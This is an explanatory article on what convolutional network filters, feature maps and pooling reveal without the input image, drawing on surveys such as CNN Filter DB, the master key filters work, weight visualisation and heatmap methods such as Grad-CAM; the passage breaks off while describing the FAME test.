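# Interpreting convolutional filters and feature maps without the input image

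## How filters, feature maps and pooling work

A convolutional neural network processes an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. The network learns these weights during training. Each filter's responses to the image form a grid called a feature map. Engineers use such networks to classify photographs, find objects in them and label them pixel by pixel. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to work out what the parts of a trained network respond to, mostly by studying filters and feature maps. Both are arrays of numbers, so anyone can display them as pictures, but it is less obvious what a person can learn from those pictures without the original image. That depends partly on pooling, the step in which a network shrinks its feature maps.

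Transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch, replaced convolutional networks as the dominant models in computer vision in 2021, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports that transformers beat convolutional networks of the same size on many benchmarks but run more slowly on phones and other small devices. Convolutional networks also still work well when training data are scarce. In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained 64 networks from scratch on rendered scenes of trees. A convolutional network performed best, and three of the four plain vision transformers labelled almost every pixel "tree".

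### From pixels to a feature map

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A filter, also called a kernel, is a smaller grid of numbers called weights. For example, a 3×3 filter might have (-1, 0, 1) in every row. Applying it to a 3×3 patch of the image means multiplying each weight by the pixel underneath and adding the nine products. If every row of the patch is (0, 0, 9), dark on the left and bright on the right, each row contributes (-1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 9, and the total is 27. The mirrored patch, with (9, 0, 0) in every row, gives -27. A patch of even brightness gives 0 however bright it is, because the weights sum to zero. The filter measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left, which makes it a crude detector of vertical edges.

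The layer next adds a bias, a single learned number that is the same at every position. A bias of -30, for example, would turn the 27 into -3. The layer then applies ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. With a bias of 0, the 27 stays the same and the -27 becomes 0, so the rest of the network receives the same value for a bright-to-dark edge as for a blank wall. The ReLU mask is the record of which responses were positive for a given image, so it changes from image to image even though the weights do not.

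So far this is one number for one patch. Slide the filter across the whole image, write down the result at each position, and the resulting grid is the feature map, or activation map. Here is a 4×4 image that contains the patch from before:

```
0  0  0  9
0  0  0  9
0  0  0  9
0  9  3  0
```

A 3×3 filter fits into it in four places, and with a bias of 0 the responses are:

```
0  27
3   9
```

The 27 at the top right comes from the patch with the clean edge. At the bottom right, the filter covers two rows of that edge, which contribute 9 each, and the row (9, 3, 0), which contributes -9, so the total is 9.

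The map is smaller than the image. A filter K pixels wide fits into an image W pixels wide in W - K + 1 positions, and designers who want to keep the original size pad the border with zeros. They can also move the filter by more than one position at a time, and the length of that step is the stride. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out, moving a filter in steps of two gives the same result as moving it in steps of one and keeping only every second output. (Strictly speaking, all of this is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the kernel first. Training finds the weights either way, so the difference has no practical effect.)

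*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes how filters are usually learned: they start as random numbers, training turns them into detectors of edges, curves and larger shapes, and the same filters are then used for every new image. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The image is 6×8 pixels, white with a black band down the middle, and the kernel is (1, -1). The output is 1 along one side of the band, -1 along the other and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere, because this kernel responds only to vertical edges. The textbook's code then discards the kernel, starts again from random weights and adjusts them to reproduce the same output from the same image. After ten rounds of adjustment, the weights in one run were 1.04 and -0.93.

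### Channels and layers

A colour image consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A filter for such an image has three slices, one per channel. At each position, the layer applies each slice to its own channel and adds the three results into a single number, so one filter still gives one feature map.

That addition lets a filter compare channels. For example, a filter can have the edge kernel from above in its red slice, the same kernel with its signs reversed in its green slice, and zeros in its blue slice. An edge from black to white then gives 27 - 27 + 0 = 0, and an edge from black to pure red gives 27, so the filter detects red edges and ignores white ones.

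A layer has many filters. In an example from Li and colleagues, the first layer applies six filters to a 32×32 colour image. Each filter is 5×5 with three slices, one per colour channel, so it has 75 weights and a bias, and it produces a 28×28 feature map. The six maps are stacked to form the input channels of the next layer, so each filter there needs six slices. Ten 5×5 filters in that layer produce ten 24×24 maps, so each filter in the layer after that needs ten slices. Each output channel always comes from the same filter, whatever the input image, so channel 4 is always the output of filter 4.

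Deeper filters are harder to interpret than those in the first layer. A first-layer filter has three slices, matching red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. Li and colleagues show the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and many of them are recognisable as slanted edges or pairs of opposing colours. A filter with six slices has no such natural display, because its weights multiply the responses of other filters. A weight of 0.8 in slice 4 can't be interpreted without knowing what filter 4 in the layer below responds to. For a filter in the tenth layer, this dependence extends back through all nine earlier layers.

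Without ReLU between them, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one convolution with a larger filter, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. ReLU breaks that equivalence by setting negative responses to 0, which lets a deep network compute things that a shallow one cannot.

The receptive field of a response is the region of the input image that can affect it, and it also grows with depth. In the example with 5×5 filters, a response in the first layer depends on 5×5 pixels and one in the second layer on 9×9. In general, L layers of filters K pixels wide, all with a stride of one, give a receptive field 1 + L × (K - 1) pixels wide. This growth is slow. With 3×3 filters, a response needs 112 layers to depend on the full width of a 224-pixel image. Designers therefore shrink the feature maps between some layers, so that a filter of the same size covers more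 of the original image.

### Three ways to shrink a feature map

Pooling replaces each small window of a feature map with a single number. The usual window is 2×2 and moves two positions at a time, so the windows do not overlap and the map halves in width and height. Pooling treats each channel separately. It has no weights to learn, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* notes, so a fixed rule determines how each window becomes a number.

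The small feature map from earlier, with 0 and 27 in its top row and 3 and 9 below, can serve as a pooling window. Max pooling keeps the largest value, 27. Average pooling gives (0 + 27 + 3 + 9) / 4 = 9.75. Taking every second value in each direction requires the least computation and keeps only the top-left value, which here is 0. A convolution with a stride of two gives the same result without computing the values that would be dropped.

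Max pooling preserves a strong response to an edge, average pooling dilutes it, and striding can skip it entirely. Skipping is usually less harmful than it looks, because in a network built with strides, training adjusts the filters to the positions that remain. According to Dive into Deep Learning, modern architectures often shrink their feature maps with stride-two convolutions and pool only at the end, where they average each map to a single number. Skipping values can still misrepresent a pattern. If responses alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 along a row, taking every second one gives all ones or all zeros, depending on the starting position.

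Max pooling became popular for its tolerance of small movements. If the 27 moves to any other corner of its window, the output is still 27. Dive into Deep Learning shows the limits of this tolerance by moving a single response of 1 across a 4×4 map. The pooled map stays the same while the response remains within one 2×2 block, but when the response crosses into the next block, the output moves to the neighbouring cell. A one-pixel shift in a fixed direction therefore has an even chance of changing the pooled map.

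Max pooling gains this tolerance by discarding the position of the 27. From the output alone, nobody can tell which of the four positions held it, or anything about the other three values except that none was larger. The documentation for *MaxUnpool2d*, a function in the widely used software library PyTorch, says that max pooling is not fully invertible because it loses this information. A program can record the position of the largest value as the image passes through, and this record is called a switch. Given the 27 and its switch, the PyTorch function puts the 27 back at the top right and fills the other three places with zeros, so the 3 and the 9 are still lost. A well-known method from 2013 uses switches this way to turn a response deep in a network back into a picture.

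Average pooling and skipping also lose information, but their route from output back to input is the same for every image. An average always gives each of the four positions a weight of one quarter, and skipping always takes the top-left value, so there is nothing to record. In max pooling, the route depends on the image. The switches that record it therefore carry some information about the particular image, and so does a picture drawn using them, even if the original image is never shown beside it. ReLU masks carry information about the image in the same way, and they remain in networks without max pooling.

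### Weights, feature maps and pictures

Someone trying to understand part of a trained network may be looking at any of three quite different objects, and published figures do not always make clear which.

The weights stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with a copy of the network can read them without running it on anything.

A feature map is specific to its input, so the same filter produces a different map from a different photograph. The map alone also gives limited information about the photograph. The 27 in the worked example could have come from rows of (0, 0, 9), from rows of (100, 100, 109), or from a patch that is black except for one pixel of brightness 27 on its right edge. Each response gives only a weighted sum of nine pixels, which many different patches could produce, although neighbouring responses narrow the possibilities because their patches overlap.

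Researchers also make pictures from the weights or the responses. The simplest pictures show the numbers directly, with large ones light and small ones dark. More complex methods start from a unit, which is the part of the network the researcher wants to interpret, either a single neuron (one filter at one position) or a whole channel. One family of methods passes an image through the network, picks out the unit's response and works backwards to the pixels, often using switches or ReLU masks supplied by that image, which is called the reference image. Another family uses no reference image and adjusts the pixels of a synthetic picture, step by step, until the unit responds strongly.

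These pictures can look alike. A crisp outline of a dog's face might reflect what the weights detect, or it might come from a photograph of a dog that was just passed through the network. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which of the weights, feature maps and pictures mean anything without the input image.

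## What 1.4 billion kernels show when no image is used

A first-layer filter already forms a small colour picture, so in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues advise displaying it as it is. These pictures can reveal something about the training. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) shows the first-layer filters of two AlexNets trained without labels. One learned from raw colour photographs, and most of its filters capture only colour. The other learned from images already passed through a Sobel filter, a fixed operation that picks out edges, and its filters act as edge detectors. A 2014 network built without max pooling also has unusual first-layer filters.

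A deeper filter has no such display, but one could still print each of its slices as a small grey picture. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels would give 64 pictures, showing 576 weights in total. But another network that computes exactly the same function can have different pictures, for two reasons.

### Reordering and rescaling

Swapping filters 4 and 9 in one layer, along with their biases, also swaps channels 4 and 9 in its output. If slices 4 and 9 are then swapped in every filter of the next layer, each slice still multiplies the same responses as before, and the sum of the products stays the same. There are about 10^89 ways to order 64 channels, and all of them give the same network, so the position of a slice on the sheet means nothing. The first layer is an exception because the image fixes the order of red, green and blue.

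The second reason is that the weights can change size without changing the network's output. If filter 4 gives a response of 27 and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 0.8, the contribution is 21.6. Multiplying all of filter 4's weights and its bias by 10 raises the response to 270, and ReLU passes it on unchanged, because ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z) for any positive a. If every weight in the next layer's slice 4 is then divided by 10, the contribution is 270 × 0.08 = 21.6 again. The output is the same for every image, but slice 4 looks ten times fainter. This also works with pooling, since the maximum or average of a window grows by the same factor as its contents. A negative factor would not work, because it would make the response negative and ReLU would turn it into 0.

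A bright slice is therefore not necessarily important. Both changes leave the pattern inside a slice unchanged, that is, the signs and relative sizes of its nine weights. Comparisons between slices from different networks should use these patterns and ignore the slices' order and overall strength.

### The survey

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, made that comparison using 1,464,797,156 kernels from 21,436 ordinary 3×3 convolutional layers in 647 publicly available networks. They count each filter's slice for one input channel as a kernel, so a filter over 64 channels contributes 64 kernels. The networks cover 11 tasks and 71 training datasets, from everyday photographs to medical scans and astronomy, and more than half (355) are ImageNet classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper analyzed only the weights, without running any images through the networks.

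Their main tool is principal component analysis. A 3×3 slice is a list of nine numbers. The analysis first subtracts the average slice, then finds the 3×3 pattern along which the slices vary most. That pattern is the first component. The second is the pattern along which they vary most once the first is out of the way, and so on up to nine. A weighted sum of the nine components rebuilds any slice exactly:

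```
slice = average slice + c1·v1 + c2·v2 + ... + c9·v9
```

The v's are the components shared by all the slices, and the c's are coefficients that differ from slice to slice. Each component accounts for a share of the total variation, and the nine shares, a1 to a9, add up to 1. If every slice in a layer were a stronger or weaker copy of one edge pattern, a1 would be 1 and the rest would be 0.

Gavrikov and Keuper turn these shares into a measure of variety, the entropy of a layer:

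```
H = -(a1·log a1 + a2·log a2 + ... + a9·log a9)     (logarithms to base 10)
```

A layer that repeats one pattern has an entropy of 0. Two equally important patterns give 0.30, and nine give the maximum, 0.95. Raising 10 to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the patterns in use. Across the collection, average entropy falls steadily with depth from 0.75 to 0.5, or from about 5.6 patterns to 3.2.

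A second measure, sparsity, is the fraction of a layer's slices that are close to zero everywhere:

```
S = (slices with all nine weights between -ε and ε) / (input channels × output channels)
```

Average sparsity is 0.12, but it varies widely between layers. In 56.5% of layers, fewer than 1% of slices are sparse, while in 9.9% more than half are. Rescaling makes sparsity a less reliable measure than entropy, since a slice can be tiny just because the filter that feeds it has large weights. Training usually penalises large weights, which discourages this imbalance, so the network probably hardly uses a slice that is near zero.

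### What the statistics can diagnose

Gavrikov and Keuper trained standard designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 60,000 images 32 pixels wide, to see what happens when a network is too big for its task. The smallest versions already performed almost perfectly, so the larger ones had far more filters than they needed. The larger networks had many more sparse slices than ImageNet classifiers, especially in the later layers. Entropy in some of the late layers fell close to 0, meaning the slices were nearly all scaled copies of one another. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories and is harder.

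Robust training has the opposite effect. Robust networks learn to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image that would fool an ordinary classifier. Those in the collection had almost no sparse slices in their deeper layers and had higher entropy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers at every depth.

Very high entropy is a bad sign, though, because random weights have no preferred pattern. To set a cutoff, Gavrikov and Keuper generated a thousand random layers for each of many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest entropies. A layer with entropy above the curve looks untrained. Inspecting the weights helped them catch networks whose trained weights had failed to load when they were building the collection. They could not find an equally principled cutoff for entropy that is too low or sparsity that is too high, and recommend judging those case by case.

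Without any images, these measures can identify layers that have barely trained or have many more filters than they need. An engineer could use them to decide which layers to shrink, or to avoid a poor starting point for training on a new task.

### How much networks differ

Gavrikov and Keuper also wanted to know whether networks trained for different purposes end up with different slices. They first divided each slice by its largest absolute weight, which removes the arbitrary scale. For each component they then made a histogram of the coefficients in each of two groups of slices, with 70 bins, and compared the two histograms. Their measure of difference, which they call drift, is:

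```
K = sum over all bins of (p - q)·log(p / q)
D = a1·K1 + a2·K2 + ... + a9·K9
```

Here p and q are the fractions of the two groups that fall in a given bin, and the shares a1 to a9 give more weight to the components that matter more. K is 0 when the histograms are identical. With only two bins and natural logarithms, K is 0.88 if one group splits 50–50 and the other 90–10, but only 0.0004 if the second group splits 51–49.

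Retraining the same design from new random weights usually changed the collection of slices as a whole very little, even though the order of the channels is arbitrary. For ResNet-9, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the drift between runs stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, it reached 0.026, about the difference between a 50–50 split and a 58–42 one.

The distributions were also similar across tasks, whether the networks classified images, found objects in them, labeled them pixel by pixel or generated new ones. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that this is partly because many networks for other tasks contain a classifier as their main component. The big exception was discriminators, which learn to tell real images from ones that a second network generates. Their slices looked almost random. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by the end of successful training, the generated images are so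 realistic that the discriminator can no longer find anything that distinguishes them from real ones.

Image type also mattered little. Medical networks stood out, but they were also extremely sparse through most of their depth, so the cause may be oversized networks rather than anything about scans. Several other outliers were based on very little data. The "plants" and "textures" categories each contained one network, and the "textures" network was a discriminator. The choice of networks can affect such results. In *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), an earlier version of the survey with 391 networks, the differences between tasks looked larger, and one outlier was a category with only one network.

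The broad finding agrees with older work. In *Exploiting Convolution Filter Patterns for Transfer Learning*, Aygün, Aytar and Ekenel (2017) sorted the 3×3 slices of AlexNet and a deeper network, VGG-16, into ten clusters each. One copy of each network was trained on ImageNet and another on photographs of places. The distribution of slices over the clusters differed between AlexNet and VGG-16 but was similar for the two copies of each network.

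Gavrikov and Keuper conclude from the small drifts that a network can be pretrained on almost any images, provided there are enough of them and they vary enough. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that a network trained on tumours and one trained on cars detect similar things. All these measures ignore which slice belongs to which filter. If a trained layer's slices were shuffled at random among its filters and channels, the components, the entropy, the sparsity and every histogram would stay exactly the same, but the network would almost certainly stop working. So we can't tell from these statistics what any one filter detects.

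### Filters with only one slice

An ordinary filter is hard to interpret partly because its pattern is spread over so many slices. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) found that, in three standard ImageNet networks, the slices of one filter often followed a common "blueprint" and differed mainly in strength. If that were always true, one small grid and a list of strengths would describe a whole filter.

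Depthwise-separable networks have a similar division built in. They replace an ordinary convolution with two steps. In the depthwise step, each filter has a single slice and slides over a single channel. The pointwise step then mixes the channels by taking weighted sums of the responses at each position separately. With 96 channels and 7×7 filters, this reduces the number of weights in a layer from 451,584 to 13,920.

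Depthwise filters are also easier to read. A single grey picture shows everything a depthwise filter does. Reordering the channels moves the picture to another place on the sheet, and rescaling changes only its contrast. A depthwise filter has only one slice, but an ordinary filter has several. If two of its input channels usually rise and fall together, training can also add a pattern to one slice and subtract it from the other with little effect on the output, which probably makes ordinary slices look messier.

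In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found that depthwise filters showed clear, repeating shapes by eye, even in the deepest layers, while random samples of ordinary slices from networks such as VGG and ResNet looked like noise. An earlier paper, *Neural Echos* (2024), had already compared depthwise filters to the way cells in the mammalian retina respond to light.

To count the shapes, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million 7×7 filters and a similar number of 5×5 ones. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to a single number between 0 and 1. As that number moves from 0 to 1, the reconstructed shape changes continuously, and they divided this range by eye into ten labelled sections. The most common shape is a bright centre with a darker surround, or the reverse. It resembles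 a "difference of Gaussians", a narrow blur minus a wide one, which responds to spots. Other shapes resemble the derivatives of that function, which respond to edges, and some are crosses.

In the small version of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, 97% of the filters matched some point on the spectrum, compared with 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer. The definition of a match is fairly loose. A 7×7 filter counts if its correlation with the nearest shape on the spectrum is at least 0.7, and at that limit the shape accounts for only about half of the variation in the filter's weights. The method worked poorly on 3×3 filters, the size that Gavrikov and Keuper studied, so Babaiee and colleagues used a different clustering technique for those and found similar spots and edges.

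The mix of shapes changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2, spots dominate the early layers and crosses become more common later, until they make up nearly all of the recognisable shapes in the last layer. In EfficientNet-B4, off-centre squares are concentrated in one layer. Babaiee and colleagues retrained it twice from new random weights and got a similar pattern both times, but they have no firm explanation for it.

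### The Master Key Filters Hypothesis

The repetition led the same group to make a stronger claim in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025). They propose that some sets of filters are general to all visual data, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or network design. This contradicts a common view that filters become more specialised with depth.

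That view owes much to a 2014 experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, who split ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a network on the man-made ones. They then copied its early layers into a new network, froze them and trained the rest on the natural objects. The more layers they copied, the worse the new network did. Babaiee and colleagues repeated this with ConvNeXt Tiny, copying only the depthwise filters. Accuracy was 86.9% whether they copied none of these filters or all of them. It was 86.2% when they shuffled the copied filters across layers, and 86.9% when they reused only the filters of the first three layers throughout the network.

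The subject of the training images mattered less than their number. A small ConvNeXt learning to recognise breeds of cat and dog reached 52.4% accuracy with frozen filters from a network trained on the same pet photographs, and 61.9% with frozen filters from a network trained on photographs of food. The food dataset has about 75,000 training images and the pet dataset about 4,000. Using pet filters to classify food lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. These results fit the idea that the filters in all these networks approach the same shapes and get closer with more data.

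The pointwise weights behaved very differently. A network that reached 87.6% on food when trained normally reached only 63.6% with frozen pointwise weights, even though those weights came from a network trained on the same food photographs. Babaiee and colleagues think that freezing these weights may make the rest of the network hard to train. They warn against concluding that everything specific to a task is in the pointwise weights, because weights that were merely specialised for food should have worked for food.

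Later in 2025, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the set to eight. They sampled 50 shapes from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced every depthwise filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match, after adjusting the shape's contrast and adding a constant. They then discarded shapes one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt accuracy least, and refined the survivors with a second search. Accuracy held up until about eight remained. The same eight also worked in other networks, with no further training:

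| Network | Depthwise filters | Original accuracy | With the 8 shapes | With 8 random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, so these networks lose nearly all their accuracy with random shapes. Babaiee and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with the eight shapes frozen. It reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for a network that learned all 6,624 of its filters as usual.

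Training with frozen shapes shows that eight shapes are enough, but not that networks would learn them on their own. The replacements in the table address that second question. They lose 3.5 to 7.2 points, which suggests that the learned filters are close to the eight shapes but not exact copies.

The eight filters are familiar from image processing. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) matched them to simple formulas. Four subtract one pixel from its neighbour, each in a different direction. Two are smoother edge detectors, one horizontal and one vertical. One blurs the image slightly and one sharpens it. When they replaced the learned shapes in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with filters computed from the formulas, accuracy on ImageNet was almost as high. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) describes networks built from such formulas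 from the start, where training finds the coefficients that combine the filters' outputs.

If thousands of filters are all spots, edges and blurs, they are easy to read, but we learn little about a filter's role in the network from knowing that it detects edges. An edge detector in a deep layer finds edges in a feature map, which might record where earlier layers responded to fur or windows. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) compared the responses of deep units with labelled concepts in images. Units in the depthwise layers responded to whole objects and their parts, which cannot be inferred from a 3×3 or 7×7 grid of weights.

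### Showing weights beside the features they connect

*Visualizing Weights* aims to supply that missing context. Voss and colleagues compare a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, which can all be read but no longer include the variable names.

Their solution is to label each unit with a picture, usually a feature visualisation, which is an image synthesised to make the unit respond strongly. They choose a unit, find the input channels with the largest weights, and show the filter's slice for each one next to that channel's picture. They worked on InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier with ordinary convolutions, in which one unit responds to cars. Pictures of the features that this unit's weights favour at each position show that its filter combines window detectors in the upper part with wheel detectors in the lower part. Without the pictures, the grids of weights show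 only that some channels count for more at the top and others at the bottom.

To inspect a filter quickly without the pictures, Voss and colleagues compress its many slices into three and display those as red, green and blue. This shows the filter's layout but not its meaning, though it can still be useful. For example, in networks that average each feature map to a single number at the end, the filters in the last few layers all appear as horizontal bands, so the effect of this pooling is visible in the weights alone.

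When the connection of interest spans two layers, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of both layers together and leave out the ReLU between them. This can make the connection easier to understand, but it can also mislead. For example, some of InceptionV1's units detect boundaries between fine texture and smooth areas. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. In simplified form, one unit computes ReLU(L - R), another computes ReLU(R - L), and a boundary detector in the next layer adds the two, so it responds to a difference in either direction. Without ReLU, the sum is (L - R) + (R - L) = 0, so someone looking only at the multiplied weights would wrongly conclude that fine texture has no effect on the detector.

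There are also too many weights to look at. Voss and colleagues generally examine the largest, and say they don't know how much the many small ones matter. The small ones could matter a lot where units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In 2021, Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with fewer connections would be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) supports this with language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. With the total number of weights held fixed, having fewer nonzero ones made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Ordinary language models still have polysemantic units. As Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains, a weight describes the same direct connection in every context, but what a unit contributes to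 the computation can change from one context to the next.

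## What a feature map shows without its image

People usually look at feature maps beside the input image, and much of what they seem to learn from the maps comes from comparing the two.

### Displaying the maps

"Interpreting what ConvNets learn," a chapter of the online textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, displays feature maps in the usual way. A small network that distinguishes cats from dogs receives a 180×180 photograph of a cat. The first layer has 32 filters, so it produces 32 maps of 178×178 responses. The chapter's code draws each map as a panel, with low responses dark and high ones bright, and arranges the panels in rows of 16. The last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 7×7 responses, which fill 32 rows with blocky panels.

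The code also adjusts each panel separately. It subtracts the panel's average, divides by its standard deviation (a measure of how much the responses vary), multiplies by 64, adds 128 and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 255. The 2×2 map from earlier, with 0 and 27 above 3 and 9, becomes:

```
68  233
86  123
```

A map a thousand times weaker, with 0 and 0.027 in the top row and 0.003 and 0.009 in the bottom row, produces the same panel. A channel that hardly responded to the cat can therefore look as active as the strongest channel in the layer. Only a channel whose responses are all 0 stays dark, because the code leaves it unchanged. The same shade can also represent different responses in different panels. A response of 0 appears as 68 here, but it could be lighter or darker in another panel.

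Drawing every panel on the same scale would make the weak maps look weak, but comparing different channels this way still isn't quite fair, because rescaling the weights can make a map stronger without changing the network's output. It is safer to compare strengths within a channel, either between positions in one map or between the maps one filter gives for two images.

Feature maps can reveal duplicate filters without the input images. Chen, Guan and colleagues (*In situ TensorView*, 2018) trained a small network with 16 first-layer filters to read handwritten digits. They added up each filter's maps over a batch of images and compared the totals. Filters 3, 4 and 9 gave nearly the same map, with correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99, and so did filters 6 and 11. If two filters both give the map a, and the next layer multiplies them by w1 and w2, the sum is w1·a + w2·a = (w1 + w2)·a, so one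 filter with the combined weight can replace both. By merging duplicates during training, Chen and colleagues cut the 16 filters to 12, and the pruned network reached 99.17% accuracy.

Inspecting the panels by eye worked less well. In the first layer of VGG-16, Chen and colleagues could easily see that three of the 64 maps matched, but found the textures in another three very hard to compare. A high correlation shows that two filters do the same job on those images, but not what that job is. To find out, researchers often look at the images that activate a unit most.

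### Different patches with the same response

The edge kernel from earlier, with (-1, 0, 1) in every row, gives 27 for all three of these patches:

| Every row of the patch | Appearance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 9) | a sharp edge | 3 × (9 - 0) = 27 |
| (0, 5, 9) | a gradual slope | 3 × (9 - 0) = 27 |
| (50, 50, 59) | the same sharp edge, but brighter | 3 × (59 - 50) = 27 |

The middle weight is 0, so the middle column of the patch has no effect. Neither does adding the same brightness to every pixel.

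The next response in the map can distinguish some of these cases. If the rows continue as (0, 0, 9, 9) and (0, 5, 9, 9), moving the kernel one pixel to the right gives 27 for the sharp edge and 12 for the slope. But the brighter edge, continued as (50, 50, 59, 59), gives 27 again, and its map is identical to the darker edge's everywhere. An image of stripes one pixel wide, with (0, 9, 0, 9, ...) in every row, gives 0 everywhere, as a blank wall does.

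Other channels can fill many of these gaps. In the cat example, the 32 first-layer maps contain about a million numbers, compared with 97,200 in the photograph, and together they hold far more information about the photograph than any one panel does. The last convolutional layer contains 25,088 numbers. According to Deep Learning with Python, deeper layers' maps carry less information about the particular input and more about its class.

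### How many pixels one response depends on

The earlier formula for the width of a receptive field assumed a stride of one. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a version for any strides:

```
r = 1 + (k1 - 1) + (k2 - 1)·s1 + (k3 - 1)·s1·s2 + ...
```

Here k1 is the width of the first layer's filter or pooling window, s1 is its stride, and so on. The strides multiply because one step in a shrunken map spans several pixels of the image. For two 3×3 convolutions, a 2×2 pooling with a stride of 2 and another 3×3 convolution, the formula gives:

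```
r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + (2·2) = 10
```

Working backwards from the last layer gives the same answer. Each response there depends on 3 pooled values along each axis, which cover 6 positions in the map before pooling. The two earlier convolutions widen that to 8 and then 10 pixels. Without pooling, the three convolutions cover only 7 pixels. Max and average pooling both give 10, while keeping every second value gives 9 because each kept value comes from a single position.

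Feature maps can become hard to interpret within a few layers. Schmelzle, Lucchi and colleagues (2017), in *Cosmological model discrimination with Deep Learning*, trained a network to identify which of five cosmological models had produced each simulated map of the matter in the universe. They displayed an input next to some of its feature maps. Some maps from the first two layers resembled the clumps of matter in the input, and others seemed to increase its contrast. When the input was noisy, some first-layer maps looked like cleaned-up copies of it. The third-layer maps were hard to interpret even with the input beside them. Every layer has 5×5 filters and a stride of 2, so by the formula a third-layer response depends on a region 29 pixels wide.

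Schmelzle and colleagues judged only a handful of these maps, all by eye. They also warn that clumps in a feature map do not necessarily appear in the same places as clumps in the input.

In bigger networks, the receptive field can be larger than the image. Araujo and colleagues calculate receptive field widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. ImageNet classifiers usually receive images 224 pixels wide, so in ResNet-101 every position in the final 7×7 map can depend on every pixel of the image.

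### Heatmaps made from feature maps

One of the most popular ways to explain a classifier's decision treats a position in the final map as if it stood for the pixels beneath it. The method is class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for networks that average each final feature map to a single number. Such a network multiplies each average by a weight for the class in question and adds up the results. Since all of this is addition and multiplication, the order can change:

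```
class score = sum over channels of (weight × sum of the channel's map)
            = sum over positions of (sum over channels of weight × response)
```

The formula leaves out the division that turns a sum into an average, which only changes the scale. Suppose the class "cat" has a weight of 2 for a channel with the map (0, 27; 3, 9), where the semicolon separates the rows, and a weight of -1 for a channel with the map (4, 0; 0, 8). The score is 2 × 39 - 12 = 66. Weighting the maps and adding them position by position gives (-4, 54; 6, 10), which also adds up to 66. The top-right position contributed 54 of the 66.

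This division of the score is exact, but the next step is an approximation. The method enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour, so the 54 becomes a bright patch over the top-right quarter.

Grad-CAM, a later version, also works for networks that do not end with averaging. It replaces the class weights with the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel's responses, averaged over the map. Deep Learning with Python applies it to a photograph of two African elephants. The heatmap is bright over the calf's ears, and the chapter concludes that the network probably uses the ears to distinguish African elephants from Indian ones. This reasoning works only if the bright positions depend on the pixels of the ears.

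### The FAME test

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested that assumption. FAME, short for Feature Activation Map Explanation, looks for the pixels that would have to change to silence one position in the final feature map. It starts from the original image and adds up the absolute responses of all the channels at that position. It then calculates the gradient of this sum with respect to every pixel and changes the image slightly:

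```
new image = image - (1/255) × gradient / (largest absolute gradient)
```

Dividing by the largest gradient moves the most influential pixel by 1/255 per step and the others by less. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the changed image and the original, converts it to grey, blurs it and scales it so that the largest value is 1. Repeating this for each position of a 7×7 map gives 49 pictures. In each picture, Zhang and Günther drew a white border around the pixels directly beneath the position.

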